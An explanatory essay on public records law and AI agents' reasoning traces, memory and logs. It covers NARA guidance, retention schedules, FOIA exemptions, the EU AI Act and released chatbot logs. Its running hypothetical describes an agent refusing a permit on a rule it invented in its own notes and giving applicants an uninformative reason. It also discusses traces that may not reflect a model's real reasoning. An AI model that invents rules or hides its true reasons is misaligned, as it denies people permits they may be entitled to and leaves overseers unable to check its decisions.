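# Public records law and the preservation of AI agents' reasoning traces

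## What does a government AI agent leave behind, and what do records laws cover?

Public records laws govern the documents that government bodies produce in their work. Archives law requires a body to keep certain documents for set periods, and freedom-of-information law gives people outside the body a right to ask for copies. Government bodies now use AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or email. Before they act, many of these models write working text known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and some agents save notes to read in later sessions. Archivists and lawyers have only begun to work out how much of this material the laws cover.

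Suppose a city lets an AI agent decide applications for street-trading permits, and a man applies to sell hot food from a cart on Mill Lane. The agent reads his form, checks a register of unpaid fines and finds none, and looks up the spot in a map database, which puts it 40 metres from a school gate. It then opens the notes it stored after earlier cases and finds a rule of thumb against allowing hot food within 50 metres of a school. No bylaw contains that rule. The agent refuses the permit and emails the man a letter that gives "unsuitable location" as the reason.

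The run takes perhaps a minute and leaves eight things behind:

- the instructions and prompt: the standing text that the city or its contractor wrote for the agent, plus the application itself
- the reasoning trace: whatever the model wrote while working out what to do, here perhaps two pages on the fines, the map and the school
- the reasoning summary: a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, which the vendor (the company that supplies the model) shows in place of the original
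- the tool calls and results: the queries that went to the two databases and the answers that came back
- the draft letter, which may have had a fuller explanation that the agent later cut
- the final letter
- the updated agent memory: a new line in the stored notes, say "Mill Lane refused, school", which the agent will read when the next application arrives
- the event log: the system's own record of inputs, tool calls, outputs, approvals and times

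The applicant receives only the letter, which does not mention the 50-metre rule. The event log would probably show that the agent opened its notes, since opening a file is a tool call like any other, but a reader would need the trace to see how the agent interpreted them.

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. The amount of computation for each token is fixed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a handicap by treating reasoning as a search. From an input *x*, the system computes a first state, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then a second, *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on, stopping at the first step *k* where a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) equals 1. Which function comes next and when the search stops both depend on the results of earlier steps.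 In the permit case, the note about schools matters only once the map has shown that the cart is near one.

A single pass through the network can apply a fixed sequence of functions, but it cannot easily use each result to choose the next function for as many rounds as the problem needs. Writing down the intermediate results overcomes this limit because the model can read them and continue computing from there. In an idealised setting that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a model that is allowed to write *t*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any computation of *t*(*n*) steps.

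The trace is working material, and developers train reasoning models to produce it because it improves the answers. *Thinking*, Anthropic's technical guide to the feature in its Claude models, describes the model restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. The model can also produce this reasoning between tool calls. *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In its sample usage report, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

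The same model writes the trace and then the answer, and labels in the output let software tell them apart. With gpt-oss, a model that customers can run on their own machines, the trace goes to a channel named "analysis" and the answer to one named "final". OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the analysis text while the agent is making tool calls, but to drop it from later turns once the final message is out. The guide to OpenAI's hosted models similarly says that inputs and outputs carry over to the next step of a conversation but reasoning tokens do not.

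Dropping text from a model's input doesn't erase it from a disk. But once the model no longer uses the trace, it survives only if somebody has arranged to store it. Customers using either company's hosted models get a summary at most, never the raw text, so the trace can be lost without any city official deciding to destroy it.

### How long the pieces last

The final letter is the item most likely to be kept, because it is stored in the city's email system and case file. Whether much of the rest is kept depends on product settings that a licensing officer may never have seen.

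By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Its main interface for reasoning models stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, while data from its hosted agents stays until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and disables stored responses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for a designated group of models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Transcripts from its hosted agent service stay until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic may hold material for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Depending on which product the city bought, the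 vendor could therefore have nothing from the Mill Lane run by evening, or keep a transcript until the city deletes it.

Event logs vary just as much. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for enterprise customers for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to keep downloading them. The activity feed in Anthropic's compliance interface goes back six years. If the city runs the database tools itself, it can log the results on its own systems and keep them for as long as it chooses. Running the query again later is a poor substitute for a log because the register of fines will have changed.

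Agent memory, by contrast, may last for years, but its contents change. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes notes stored as files on storage that the customer controls. The agent checks them before it starts a task, and it can create, rewrite, rename or delete them. Anthropic automatically instructs the model to record its status, progress and thoughts there, so some reasoning may end up in the notes. If the agent changes "50 metres" to "100 metres" in May, the version behind the March refusal is gone unless the city saved old versions. The vendor-hosted alternative handles this better. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, it logs every change, traceable to an agent and a session, and lets the customer roll changes back. The customer can also redact content from the history.

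The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) recommends that cities keep an AI-written draft until the approved version is out, and keep any AI analysis that directly informed a permit decision for as long as the case itself. The League also warns cities about vendors that delete chat logs after 30 days when those logs are public records. The minimum log it proposes includes the tool, the date and department, the general purpose, the document or decision that used the output, who approved it, and whether sensitive data was involved. A city could keep this minimum log and still have no record of why the cart was refused, though the League does want fuller logs where AI informs permitting.

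### The duty to keep and the duty to disclose

Each records law has its own definition of a record, meaning the recorded information that the law obliges a public body to manage. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) counts any interaction, "input and output", that relates to public business as a public record. The New Zealand government holds that using AI does not change what counts as a public record. The test for US federal agencies is narrower, because information must also merit preservation as evidence or for its content, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. It is unclear whether a reasoning trace counts as output under wording like Washington's, since vendors charge for it as output but it is not the output that the user asked for.

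Once something is a record, it falls under a retention schedule, an approved rule that sets how long a body must keep a class of records and when it may destroy them. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a legal analysis from the University of North Carolina, explains how this works in North Carolina. Officials may destroy a public record only as a schedule allows, and the schedule classifies records by content, regardless of format. A chatbot conversation that helped a manager choose between job candidates may belong with the personnel records. A complaint that a resident types into the city's chatbot belongs with the complaints. Officials may destroy many drafts and working papers once the final version is approved, provided that nobody needs them to support its analysis or conclusions. That condition could matter for Mill Lane,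 because the letter contains no analysis.

The duty to disclose, by contrast, applies when somebody requests records. The body then searches and hands over what it has, except for anything an exemption covers. Some exemptions protect personal or confidential information. Another, the deliberative process exemption, lets a body withhold advice and discussion that preceded a government decision.

The US Supreme Court distinguished the duty to disclose records from the duty to keep them in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). Henry Kissinger's secretaries had listened in on his telephone calls and written up notes of them. In late 1976, while still Secretary of State, he moved the notes out of the State Department and gave them to the Library of Congress. Journalists and others then asked the department for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court held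 that the department had not "withheld" the notes, since it no longer had them, even if Kissinger had removed them unlawfully. The Act gives access to documents that an agency has created and retained, but any duty to create or retain them comes from the Federal Records Act. The Court also found that private parties cannot sue under the federal records statutes to recover removed documents, because recovering them is the responsibility of the agency, the Archivist and the Attorney General. It left open whether somebody could sue those officials for failing to act. A requester can therefore go to court over a reasoning trace that an agency still holds, but is in a much weaker position if the agency has already let it be deleted.

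A document can easily fall under one duty but not the other. In Washington State, agencies must keep some records that they may not show. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 40.14.030*, restricted records transferred to the state archives generally stay closed until 75 years after their creation, and confidentiality rules in health and other laws can keep them closed longer. If the fines register had returned another trader's medical details by mistake, a city might have to keep them in the case file and refuse to release them to anyone who asked.

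The Department of Justice's *What is an "Agency Record?"* (1980) advised that "records" under the Freedom of Information Act include all tangible recordings of information, whether or not the Federal Records Act covers them. One court had counted a film about tuna fishing as a record, while another had excluded the rifle and bullet fragments from the Kennedy assassination, which held no information in language or symbols. Notes that an employee makes voluntarily, shows to nobody and may throw away at will are an exception. Agent memory would be hard to fit within that exception because it is used in the next applicant's case. The department's *Recordkeeping Procedures Examined* (1981) stated that nearly everything in an agency's physical possession is open to request, but that agencies need not keep all of it indefinitely.

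Whether someone can obtain a trace can therefore depend on when they request it. Suppose a schedule allows a city in Washington State to delete a trace on Wednesday. If someone requests it on Tuesday, the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 44-14-03005* forbids the city from deleting it until the city has resolved the request. A request made on Thursday may come after the city has already deleted the trace.

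### The dispute over traces

The man on Mill Lane has a two-word reason for the refusal. An event log could show that the agent opened its notes, and a saved copy of the notes could show the 50-metre rule, but only the trace might show that the rule led to the refusal. He could question a human officer about the decision, but a model questioned afterwards writes a new explanation, which may not match what happened during the run. Nwadike and colleagues make a related point about testing models, arguing that final answers alone give little help in diagnosing the process behind them.

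AI logs have already revealed details that official paperwork left out. According to Coates' Canons, a reporter who requested ChatGPT logs from cities across Washington State in 2025 found that an employee had asked for contract requirements that would exclude one software vendor "without explicitly saying so". The city later awarded a $2.7 million contract to the competitor that the employee had asked ChatGPT to favour. The log was powerful evidence because it contained the employee's own words. What a reasoning trace is evidence of is a separate question, because a model generated its text.

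Some people doubt the value of traces because a trace may omit what drove the decision, or give a reason that played no part in it. Even Nwadike and colleagues, who favour traces, say evaluators have to test them for faithfulness, meaning whether a trace reflects the information and steps the model relied on.

The doubters also expect traces to change once people rely on them. If journalists and judges read traces, vendors and agencies have a reason to prefer models whose traces read well, which could change the text without improving the decisions. A similar worry came up in 1977, when the Archivist asked to inspect Kissinger's telephone notes and the State Department's Legal Adviser objected that inspection would discourage officials from creating such material. Secretaries can stop taking notes, but a model that needs written steps to get through a hard case would probably keep writing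 them, and a reader might not easily notice that they had become less accurate.

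## Do agencies have to keep reasoning traces and agent memory?

For US federal agencies, the closest thing to an answer is AC 11.2026, a memo on AI materials that the National Archives (NARA) issued on 21 August 2026. It interprets the Federal Records Act, which does not bind the city in the Mill Lane case because cities come under state law. If the food cart had stood on federal land, and a federal agency had run the same AI agent with the same stored notes and sent the same letter, that agency would have a decent argument for discarding the reasoning trace and a much weaker one for discarding the agent's memory.

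Both arguments involve some guesswork, because NARA wrote the memo with chatbots in mind. The five common uses it lists are answering research questions, summarising documents, preparing a first draft, transcribing or summarising a meeting, and revising a document. Each starts with a person giving the AI an instruction, and presumably ends with that person looking at the result. The memo mentions neither AI agents nor reasoning traces, though NARA leaves room for more guidance as new uses emerge.

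### The test for a federal record

Section 3301 of title 44 of the US Code defines federal records as recorded information, in any format, that meets two conditions. A federal agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in connection with public business. The information must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did and how it is organised, or because the data in it is informative.

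NARA explains what these words mean in practice. An agency "makes" information when the agency, its employees or its contractors create or record it in the course of official duties. Preserving means filing or storing something systematically. Information is "appropriate for preservation" if the agency ought to keep it, even when its existing retention policies don't mention it. (The meaning of "received" matters mostly for material that stays with a vendor, which raises problems of its own.)

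NARA then gives six circumstances that bear on the question. They are whether the agency:

- used the information in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it
- integrated it into agency systems
- had control over it
- must keep it for some other business or legal reason

The memo does not weight these or state how many are enough. Each agency makes the decision for itself.

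NARA's examples are stricter than the six circumstances suggest. A prompt is likely to be a record if somebody saved it in an agency system and also circulated it or used it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. AI output similarly needs both saving and official use. The other likely records are:

- AI meeting summaries that people circulate or treat as the official record
- audit trails that an agency captures and uses
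- paperwork on buying and running AI platforms
- copies of agency records used for training AI
- algorithms, models or code written by or for the agency

The likely non-records include query results that the agency never acts on, audit trails that serve only an employee's convenience, meeting notes for the user's own recollection, and data that the government doesn't own. The memo also lists off-the-shelf software, but this entry covers only the software itself. A prompt that an official types into ChatGPT goes through the same test as any other prompt. The entry has caused some confusion, as when Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records.

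Neither list covers AI output that an agency acts on but never saves. Such output doesn't fit the first list, because nobody captured it, or the second, because the agency acted on it. An agent's reasoning trace could easily fall into this gap. The words "appropriate for preservation" ought to close it, since otherwise an agency could avoid having records by not saving anything. But a records officer who works from the lists may not consider those words. In a social media post, Marcum (2026) read the memo as making prompts records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems.

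### Audit trails and the two scenarios

NARA uses "audit trail" to mean a log of the queries and results in an AI system. Some products let users switch this log on or off. NARA discusses two scenarios in which the audit trail has a different status.

In the first, an employee exploring topics for a white paper asks an AI platform a question. She has switched on the audit trail in case she wants to look back. Then the focus of her assignment changes, and she never saves the exchange in an agency system, shows it to a colleague or uses it in her research. The exchange is therefore likely a non-record.

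In the second, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, so it captures that person's trail for a certain period and investigates. The agency's file plan requires such material to go in the investigation file. The captured trail is now a federal record, though merely retaining it in the AI system had not made it one.

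This is reasonable for employees. If nobody investigates, the log of their clicks is a by-product of work they documented elsewhere, and the agency can ask them about that work. But an AI agent's event log may be the only account of how the agency handled a case. Under the second scenario, it might become a record only once somebody had reason to investigate. Until then, the agency could delete it without an approved retention schedule, as it can any non-record. If the agent had applied its 50-metre rule to every food cart for a year, the logs that could reveal the pattern might be deleted before anyone suspected it.

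An agency can avoid this result by deciding in advance that it needs the logs. In NARA's example, freedom-of-information staff use AI to search for documents. Their agency may require them to keep the prompts in each case file, because it might later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The memo allows a licensing office to adopt the same rule for its agent's logs and traces, but does not require it.

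### Applying the test to the licensing agent

NARA has not applied its six circumstances to an AI agent. The table shows one way they might apply to the Mill Lane refusal if a federal agency had issued it.

| Circumstance | Reasoning trace | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Used in official business | Yes, if use by the model counts | Yes, in each case where the agent reads it |
| Relied on in a decision | By the model, perhaps by no official | By the model, in many decisions |
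| Circulated | Probably not | Only to later runs of the agent |
| Integrated into agency systems | Only if the agency saves it | Yes, if the notes are on agency storage |
| Under the agency's control | Depends on the product | Yes, if the agency hosts the notes |
| Needed for another business or legal reason | Possibly, if the man appeals | Probably, as the only written form of the rule |

Disagreement about the trace would mostly be over whether the agency relied on it. The agency could argue that it relied on the refusal letter instead, since no official read the trace. But the agency had handed the decision to the agent, and the model worked out its answer by reading back what it had written in the trace. In that sense, the decision depended on the trace more directly than an official's decision depends on a briefing paper. This second view seems better, because under the first an agency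 would have fewer records to keep each time it took a person out of a decision.

The agency might also compare the trace to rough notes, which NARA treats as personal files if nobody circulates them or relies on them in making a decision. The comparison has some force, because both are full of false starts. But NARA's category covers notes that serve only a person's own purpose or convenience, such as reminders. The agent wrote the trace while doing the agency's work, and nobody kept it for personal reasons.

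None of this quite proves that the agency must keep the trace. Section 3101 of the same title requires agencies to "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions. According to *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (D.C. Cir. 1993), the documentation must also supply the information needed to protect the rights of people whom the agency's activities directly affect. "Unsuitable location" looks inadequate by that standard. Keeping the trace could fix the problem, but so could having an official write down the full reasons.

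The case for keeping agent memory is stronger. The rule against hot food within 50 metres of a school operates as agency policy, though no official adopted it, and NARA expects an agency's rules on AI materials to document how basic policies are formulated and carried out. The agent relies on its notes when it decides cases, so they fall outside the personal-files category even if they look like the reminders that category covers.

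The Act forbids an agency to destroy a record without the Archivist's approval. If the agent's notes are records, an agent that overwrites its 50-metre rule could therefore be destroying a record unlawfully. The agency would need either an approved schedule that allows such changes or a system that keeps old versions. The memo doesn't cover software that edits federal records by itself.

The standing instructions that the agency or its contractor wrote for the agent are probably the most likely to be kept as records, because they resemble the "algorithms, models, or code" that NARA lists as likely records. An agency that followed NARA's examples closely could end up with good records of the agent's instructions but poor records of its actions.

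### Deleting the trace when the letter goes out

Even if a trace is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. The National Archives suggests that some AI records will fall under its *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which covers short-lived records across the government. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and can destroy when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist to help create a later record.

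The memo briefly describes item 020, which lets an agency destroy an intermediary record, meaning one used to create a subsequent record, once the subsequent record exists. When the agent uses its trace to write the refusal letter, the trace is the intermediary record and the letter is the subsequent one. The system could delete the trace a minute after sending the letter, and the agency could cite an approved schedule for doing so. The agency could also automate this deletion for every case.

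The schedule has conditions that this summary leaves out. An intermediary record must exist for the "sole purpose" of creating the later one. The agency must not need it to meet legal or financial obligations, or to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". The schedule is also stricter about timing, because the agency may destroy the intermediary record only when it creates or updates the final one or when it no longer needs the intermediary record for business, whichever is later. If an applicant can appeal a refusal, the agency would probably need the material at least until the time for appeal had passed.

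The most useful passage for the man with the cart is in the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023). Item 020 does not cover early versions that include information, such as comments and annotations, "demonstrating decision making" that the final record does not capture. If the trace describes how the agent applied the 50-metre rule and the letter doesn't mention the rule, the trace seems to contain such information. Item 010 wouldn't help the agency either, because it has the same condition about evidence of decision-making.

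However, the same document's examples of intermediary records include rough calculations, dictation recordings and drafts without significant changes. A trace that only adds up fees or checks that a form is complete would fit easily among them. Whether a trace can be deleted therefore depends on what it and the letter contain, and someone would have to compare the two first. No office will do that by hand for thousands of permits. In practice, the agency would choose a default for a whole class of cases, and an official who had read only the memo would probably choose a looser one than an official who had read the schedule.

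The less the letter explains, the stronger the reason to keep the trace, so an agency could delete traces early more safely if its agent wrote full reasons into each letter. Applicants would also benefit, provided those were the real reasons. The agency might also argue that a trace is such poor evidence of why a model acted that the exclusion does not apply. That argument depends on how accurately traces reflect the model's actual reasoning, which is an empirical question.

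Agent memory doesn't fit item 020, because notes that the agent uses in many cases don't exist for the sole purpose of creating one letter. It also isn't transitory if the agent keeps using it for years. The agency would need to find another schedule or ask NARA to approve a new one, and until then it could not lawfully destroy notes that are records.

### Could the final letter replace the trace?

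A US appeals court dealt with a similar question about email in *Armstrong*. In the 1980s the National Security Council and the Executive Office of the President had about 1,300 employees on an email system. Staff were supposed to print any message that qualified as a federal record, and the agencies managed the paper as the official copy. The printout contained only what was on the screen, so it could leave out who had sent the message, who had received it and when. A message to a group might show only "List A" instead of the recipients' names.

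On 19 January 1989, the last full day of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the National Security Archive, a private research organisation, asked for everything on the system. Together with other researchers and groups, it sued to stop the government from deleting the files. The government argued that printing the files was enough. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1993, because the paper copies could lack information integral to the electronic originals. K&L Gates' *Preservation of Email Required under Federal Records Act* (2004) quotes the court's description of the printouts as "dismembered documents indeed". The court held that once a set of electronic documents qualified as records, agencies could not choose to "automatically lop off a predesignated part" from all of them.

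*Armstrong* undermines any general claim that a final document makes its electronic source disposable. It gives less support for keeping reasoning traces, because the court was comparing two versions of the same message. A refusal letter is a different document from the trace behind it, and the agency may deny that the trace was ever a record.

The analogy is closer if the agency saves the transcript of the whole run. An agency that kept the transcript as a record but used software to strip out everything labelled as reasoning would be removing a predesignated part of a whole series of documents. So would an agency that held the original trace but kept only the vendor's summary of it. A court might accept that argument, though none has yet had to apply *Armstrong* to AI output.

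The lower court in *Armstrong* also faulted the agencies for not supervising how staff managed electronic records, though they did so for paper ones. An office that lets an agent decide which of its own notes to delete could face the same criticism.

The government won the next case on appeal. In 1995 the Archivist issued a schedule instructing agencies to dispose of email and word-processing files on personal computers once they had copied them to a paper or electronic recordkeeping system. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in *Public Citizen v. John Carlin, Archivist of the United States* (Ginsburg, 1999). Agencies could keep paper copies instead of electronic files, even though electronic files are easier to search. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2000.

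An agency might cite this ruling to support deleting traces, but Ginsburg found the schedule reasonable largely because the content had already been copied into a recordkeeping system, so there was no risk of losing information. When an agency deletes a trace under item 020, no copy remains, and anything the letter omits is lost. The court had also deferred to the Archivist's reading of the statute, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A judge today would probably examine more closely a schedule that let agencies delete the only account of a decision.

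Outsiders could at least bring such a challenge. *Kissinger* had left open whether anybody could sue officials who fail to protect records. In an earlier round of *Armstrong* in 1991, the D.C. Circuit held that private parties can ask a court to review whether an agency's recordkeeping guidelines comply with the Act. If officials destroy records in breach of those guidelines and the agency head and the Archivist do nothing, private parties can also sue to make them notify Congress and ask the Attorney General to act. The man with the cart could challenge a written policy of deleting traces more easily than the loss of his own trace.

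### The argument over NARA's approach

Critics of the memo think it requires agencies to keep too little. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published by the law and security site Just Security, that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. The worry makes sense, because a right of access is of little use for material that agencies didn't have to keep. Marcum also complained that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment on the policy.

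A year earlier, the U.S. Army (2025) had asked for more, telling the owners of its AI systems that their duties extend to all user interactions, including prompts.

NARA's position has considerable support, however. Congress itself put the requirement that records be preserved or appropriate for preservation in the statute, and those words would have little effect if everything an official typed were a record. The Act also aims to control the quantity of records and to dispose of some of them sensibly. Ginsburg pointed out that when Congress passed the disposal law in the 1940s, its main concern was that agencies were keeping too much.

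The quantities would now be enormous. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an official put the number of AI users across government at over 3.4 million in May 2026. If each sent only five prompts per working day, they would generate 17 million exchanges daily, before counting reasoning traces. Storing the text might be affordable, but it would be much harder to decide how long to keep each item, search it all when a records request arrives and remove private information. The Archivist made a related point when he defended the 1995 schedule, saying that records are useful only if staff can find them and see which piece of business they belong to.

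Fairness between tools is also a concern. An official who thinks through a problem on a walk creates no record, and one who writes on a notepad and throws the page away usually creates none either. It would be strange if asking a chatbot the same half-formed question created a record for the archives. NARA's approach is to treat the chatbot like the notepad until somebody uses its output.

This defence works well for the situations that NARA describes, where an official does the thinking and can explain it afterwards, but less well when an agent decides a case by itself. No official then has the reasons in mind, and the notepad in this comparison belongs to the agent, which is the only one that worked through the facts. The point about volume is weaker too, because a licensing office knows which runs ended in a refusal and could keep those without keeping 17 million exchanges a day. The memo's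 principles could accommodate that distinction, since reliance in decision-making is already one of the six circumstances, but NARA has not told agencies how to apply it when the AI makes the decision.

### The president's conversations with Grok

In autumn 2026 a separate dispute arose over chatbot conversations at the White House, under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. Earlier that year, in April, the Justice Department had issued an opinion that the Act was unconstitutional. Thirteen Senate Democrats then objected that the White House had loosened its rules on keeping documents, Good Morning America reported. The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued. In May, Judge John D. Bates found the Act likely to be constitutional and ordered White House staff to comply with it, according to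 *History depends on records that weren't built to last* (Melendez, 2026).

On 1 October, news outlets reported that President Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. According to the reports, he asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks after the meeting.

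On 28 October, the House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published a letter about this from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia to President Trump. Raskin and Garcia asked whether the reports were true. They also told Trump that any prompts he, his staff or his advisers had submitted to AI chatbots in carrying out official duties belong to the United States, along with the outputs, and that the law requires them to be preserved. One reason they gave was that a chatbot's owner can adjust its answers to suit his own interests, so the public needs to know what advice the president received. Without the prompts and outputs, outsiders cannot check whether Grok influenced the decision or merely agreed with one Trump had already made.

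The letter's legal claim is broader than anything in NARA's memo, partly because the presidential and federal statutes define records differently. As the letter quotes it, the presidential definition covers documentary material that the president, the immediate staff or advisory units create or receive in the course of activities relating to official duties. The quoted text doesn't include the federal definition's condition that the material be preserved or appropriate for preservation. A president who asked a chatbot an idle question about official business might therefore well create a record, even though the employee in NARA's first scenario can ask an idle question about her white paper without creating one.

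It is doubtful that this would extend to Grok's reasoning trace. If the company that runs the chatbot never displayed the trace, it is hard to argue that the president or the staff created or received it. Enforcement is also uncertain. The D.C. Circuit held in 1991 that courts cannot review a president's own decisions about creating, managing and disposing of records under the Act, though it later allowed limited review of guidelines that define which records are presidential. Bates's order applies to White House staff.

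### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement doesn't depend on someone deciding afterwards that a log was useful enough to count as a record, as NARA's second scenario does.

The Act doesn't define an event, but Article 12 describes what the logs are for. They must capture events relevant to identifying situations where the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and to monitoring how it performs after it goes on the market and while an organisation is using it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the logs must include at least the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the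 result. These are all typical contents of an event log. A regulator could perhaps argue that a reasoning step is an event when it leads to a refusal, but the natural reading is that a provider can comply without keeping the trace.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for decisions that people can challenge in court, though it is longer than the minute a trace might be kept under a careless reading of item 020.

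These duties do not yet apply. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A permit to sell hot food from a cart is probably not an essential service, so a European city that ran the Mill Lane agent might have no duty under the Act to log anything, even after December 2027.

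## Can the public obtain an agent's reasoning traces?

Nobody seems to have obtained a government agent's reasoning trace through a records request yet. Requesters have instead asked for chatbot logs, which contain officials' prompts and the chatbot's answers, with very mixed results. One city manager in Georgia released almost three years of his conversations, while the US housing department withheld more than 100 documents. The refusals are probably the better guide to how agencies would respond to a request for a trace, because most rely on exemptions for unfinished work, and an agency could easily describe a trace as unfinished work.

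### What the released logs revealed

In 2025 two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials in Washington State. The logs exposed the employee who wanted contract terms that would exclude a software vendor, but much of their content was routine. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the state's request for proposals and asked it for a letter with "some facts about violence in native communities". About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output fully or in part. KNKX also found that many AI-written documents carried no label, contrary to state guidelines, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations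 may be limited*.

The Texas Department of Transportation released many staff conversations with ChatGPT in the same year. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg mentions them in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's article *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, released far more. In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot transcripts used in making laws. He reports in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) that some governments cited legal privileges and refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent an export of his ChatGPT history containing all 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

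In December 2025 Spell found another county's proposed rules for data centres and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3-0, and one member praised whoever had put it together. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, reports that Spell had not held the public hearing that state law required for the zoning decision. When residents demanded answers, he asked ChatGPT to reword a reply "without sound like we broke the law". Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the ordinance also referred to a zoning district the city doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

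A careful resident could have found the zoning error by reading the ordinance, but only the logs showed how quickly the text was produced and how Spell prepared his answer to the complaints.

An AI agent's files would contain much less text typed by a person. In the Mill Lane case, a person would have typed only the application and the agent's standing instructions. A request for "ChatGPT conversations" might also miss an agent's records altogether, because its trace, stored notes and event log are not obviously conversations. A requester who wants these records would do better to name each one.

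### Predecisional and deliberative

The deliberative process exemption covers a document only if it is both predecisional and deliberative. A predecisional document was created before the agency made its decision. A deliberative document is part of the process of deciding, such as advice, a recommendation or a discussion of options. The news site Broad + Liberty, quoting the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, says the exemption is meant to encourage "open, frank discussions on matters of policy". Without it, staff may withhold unpopular advice because they expect it to be made public.

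The letter to the man on Mill Lane falls outside the exemption because it announces the decision. The trace looks predecisional, since the model wrote it before the letter, but only some of its lines look deliberative. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the US Supreme Court distinguished papers that reflect deliberation from purely factual material, which agencies generally have to release. The lines on unpaid fines and the distance to the school are factual, while those in which the model works out what the stored note means for his application look more like deliberation. An agency could therefore release the factual lines and black out the reasoning he needs.

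Agent memory is harder to withhold on this ground. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not protect an agency's working law, meaning the rules and interpretations it applies. The 50-metre rule fits that description well if the agent applies it to every cart. These are federal cases, though, and a city would rely on its state's exemptions, which can be wider.

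Federal agencies may also release deliberative material that the exemption covers. Since 2016, the Freedom of Information Act has allowed them to withhold it only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. To withhold a reasoning trace, an agency would have to explain whose frankness disclosure would put at risk.

### The housing department, Colorado Springs and Pennsylvania

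The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has gone furthest in applying the exemption to AI. Democracy Forward, a nonprofit, requested records of how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had used AI at HUD to identify regulations to change or eliminate. HUD withheld over 100 documents, claiming that the exemption covered AI prompts and "deliberative AI input", according to Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*. It also claimed the presidential communications privilege for some records.

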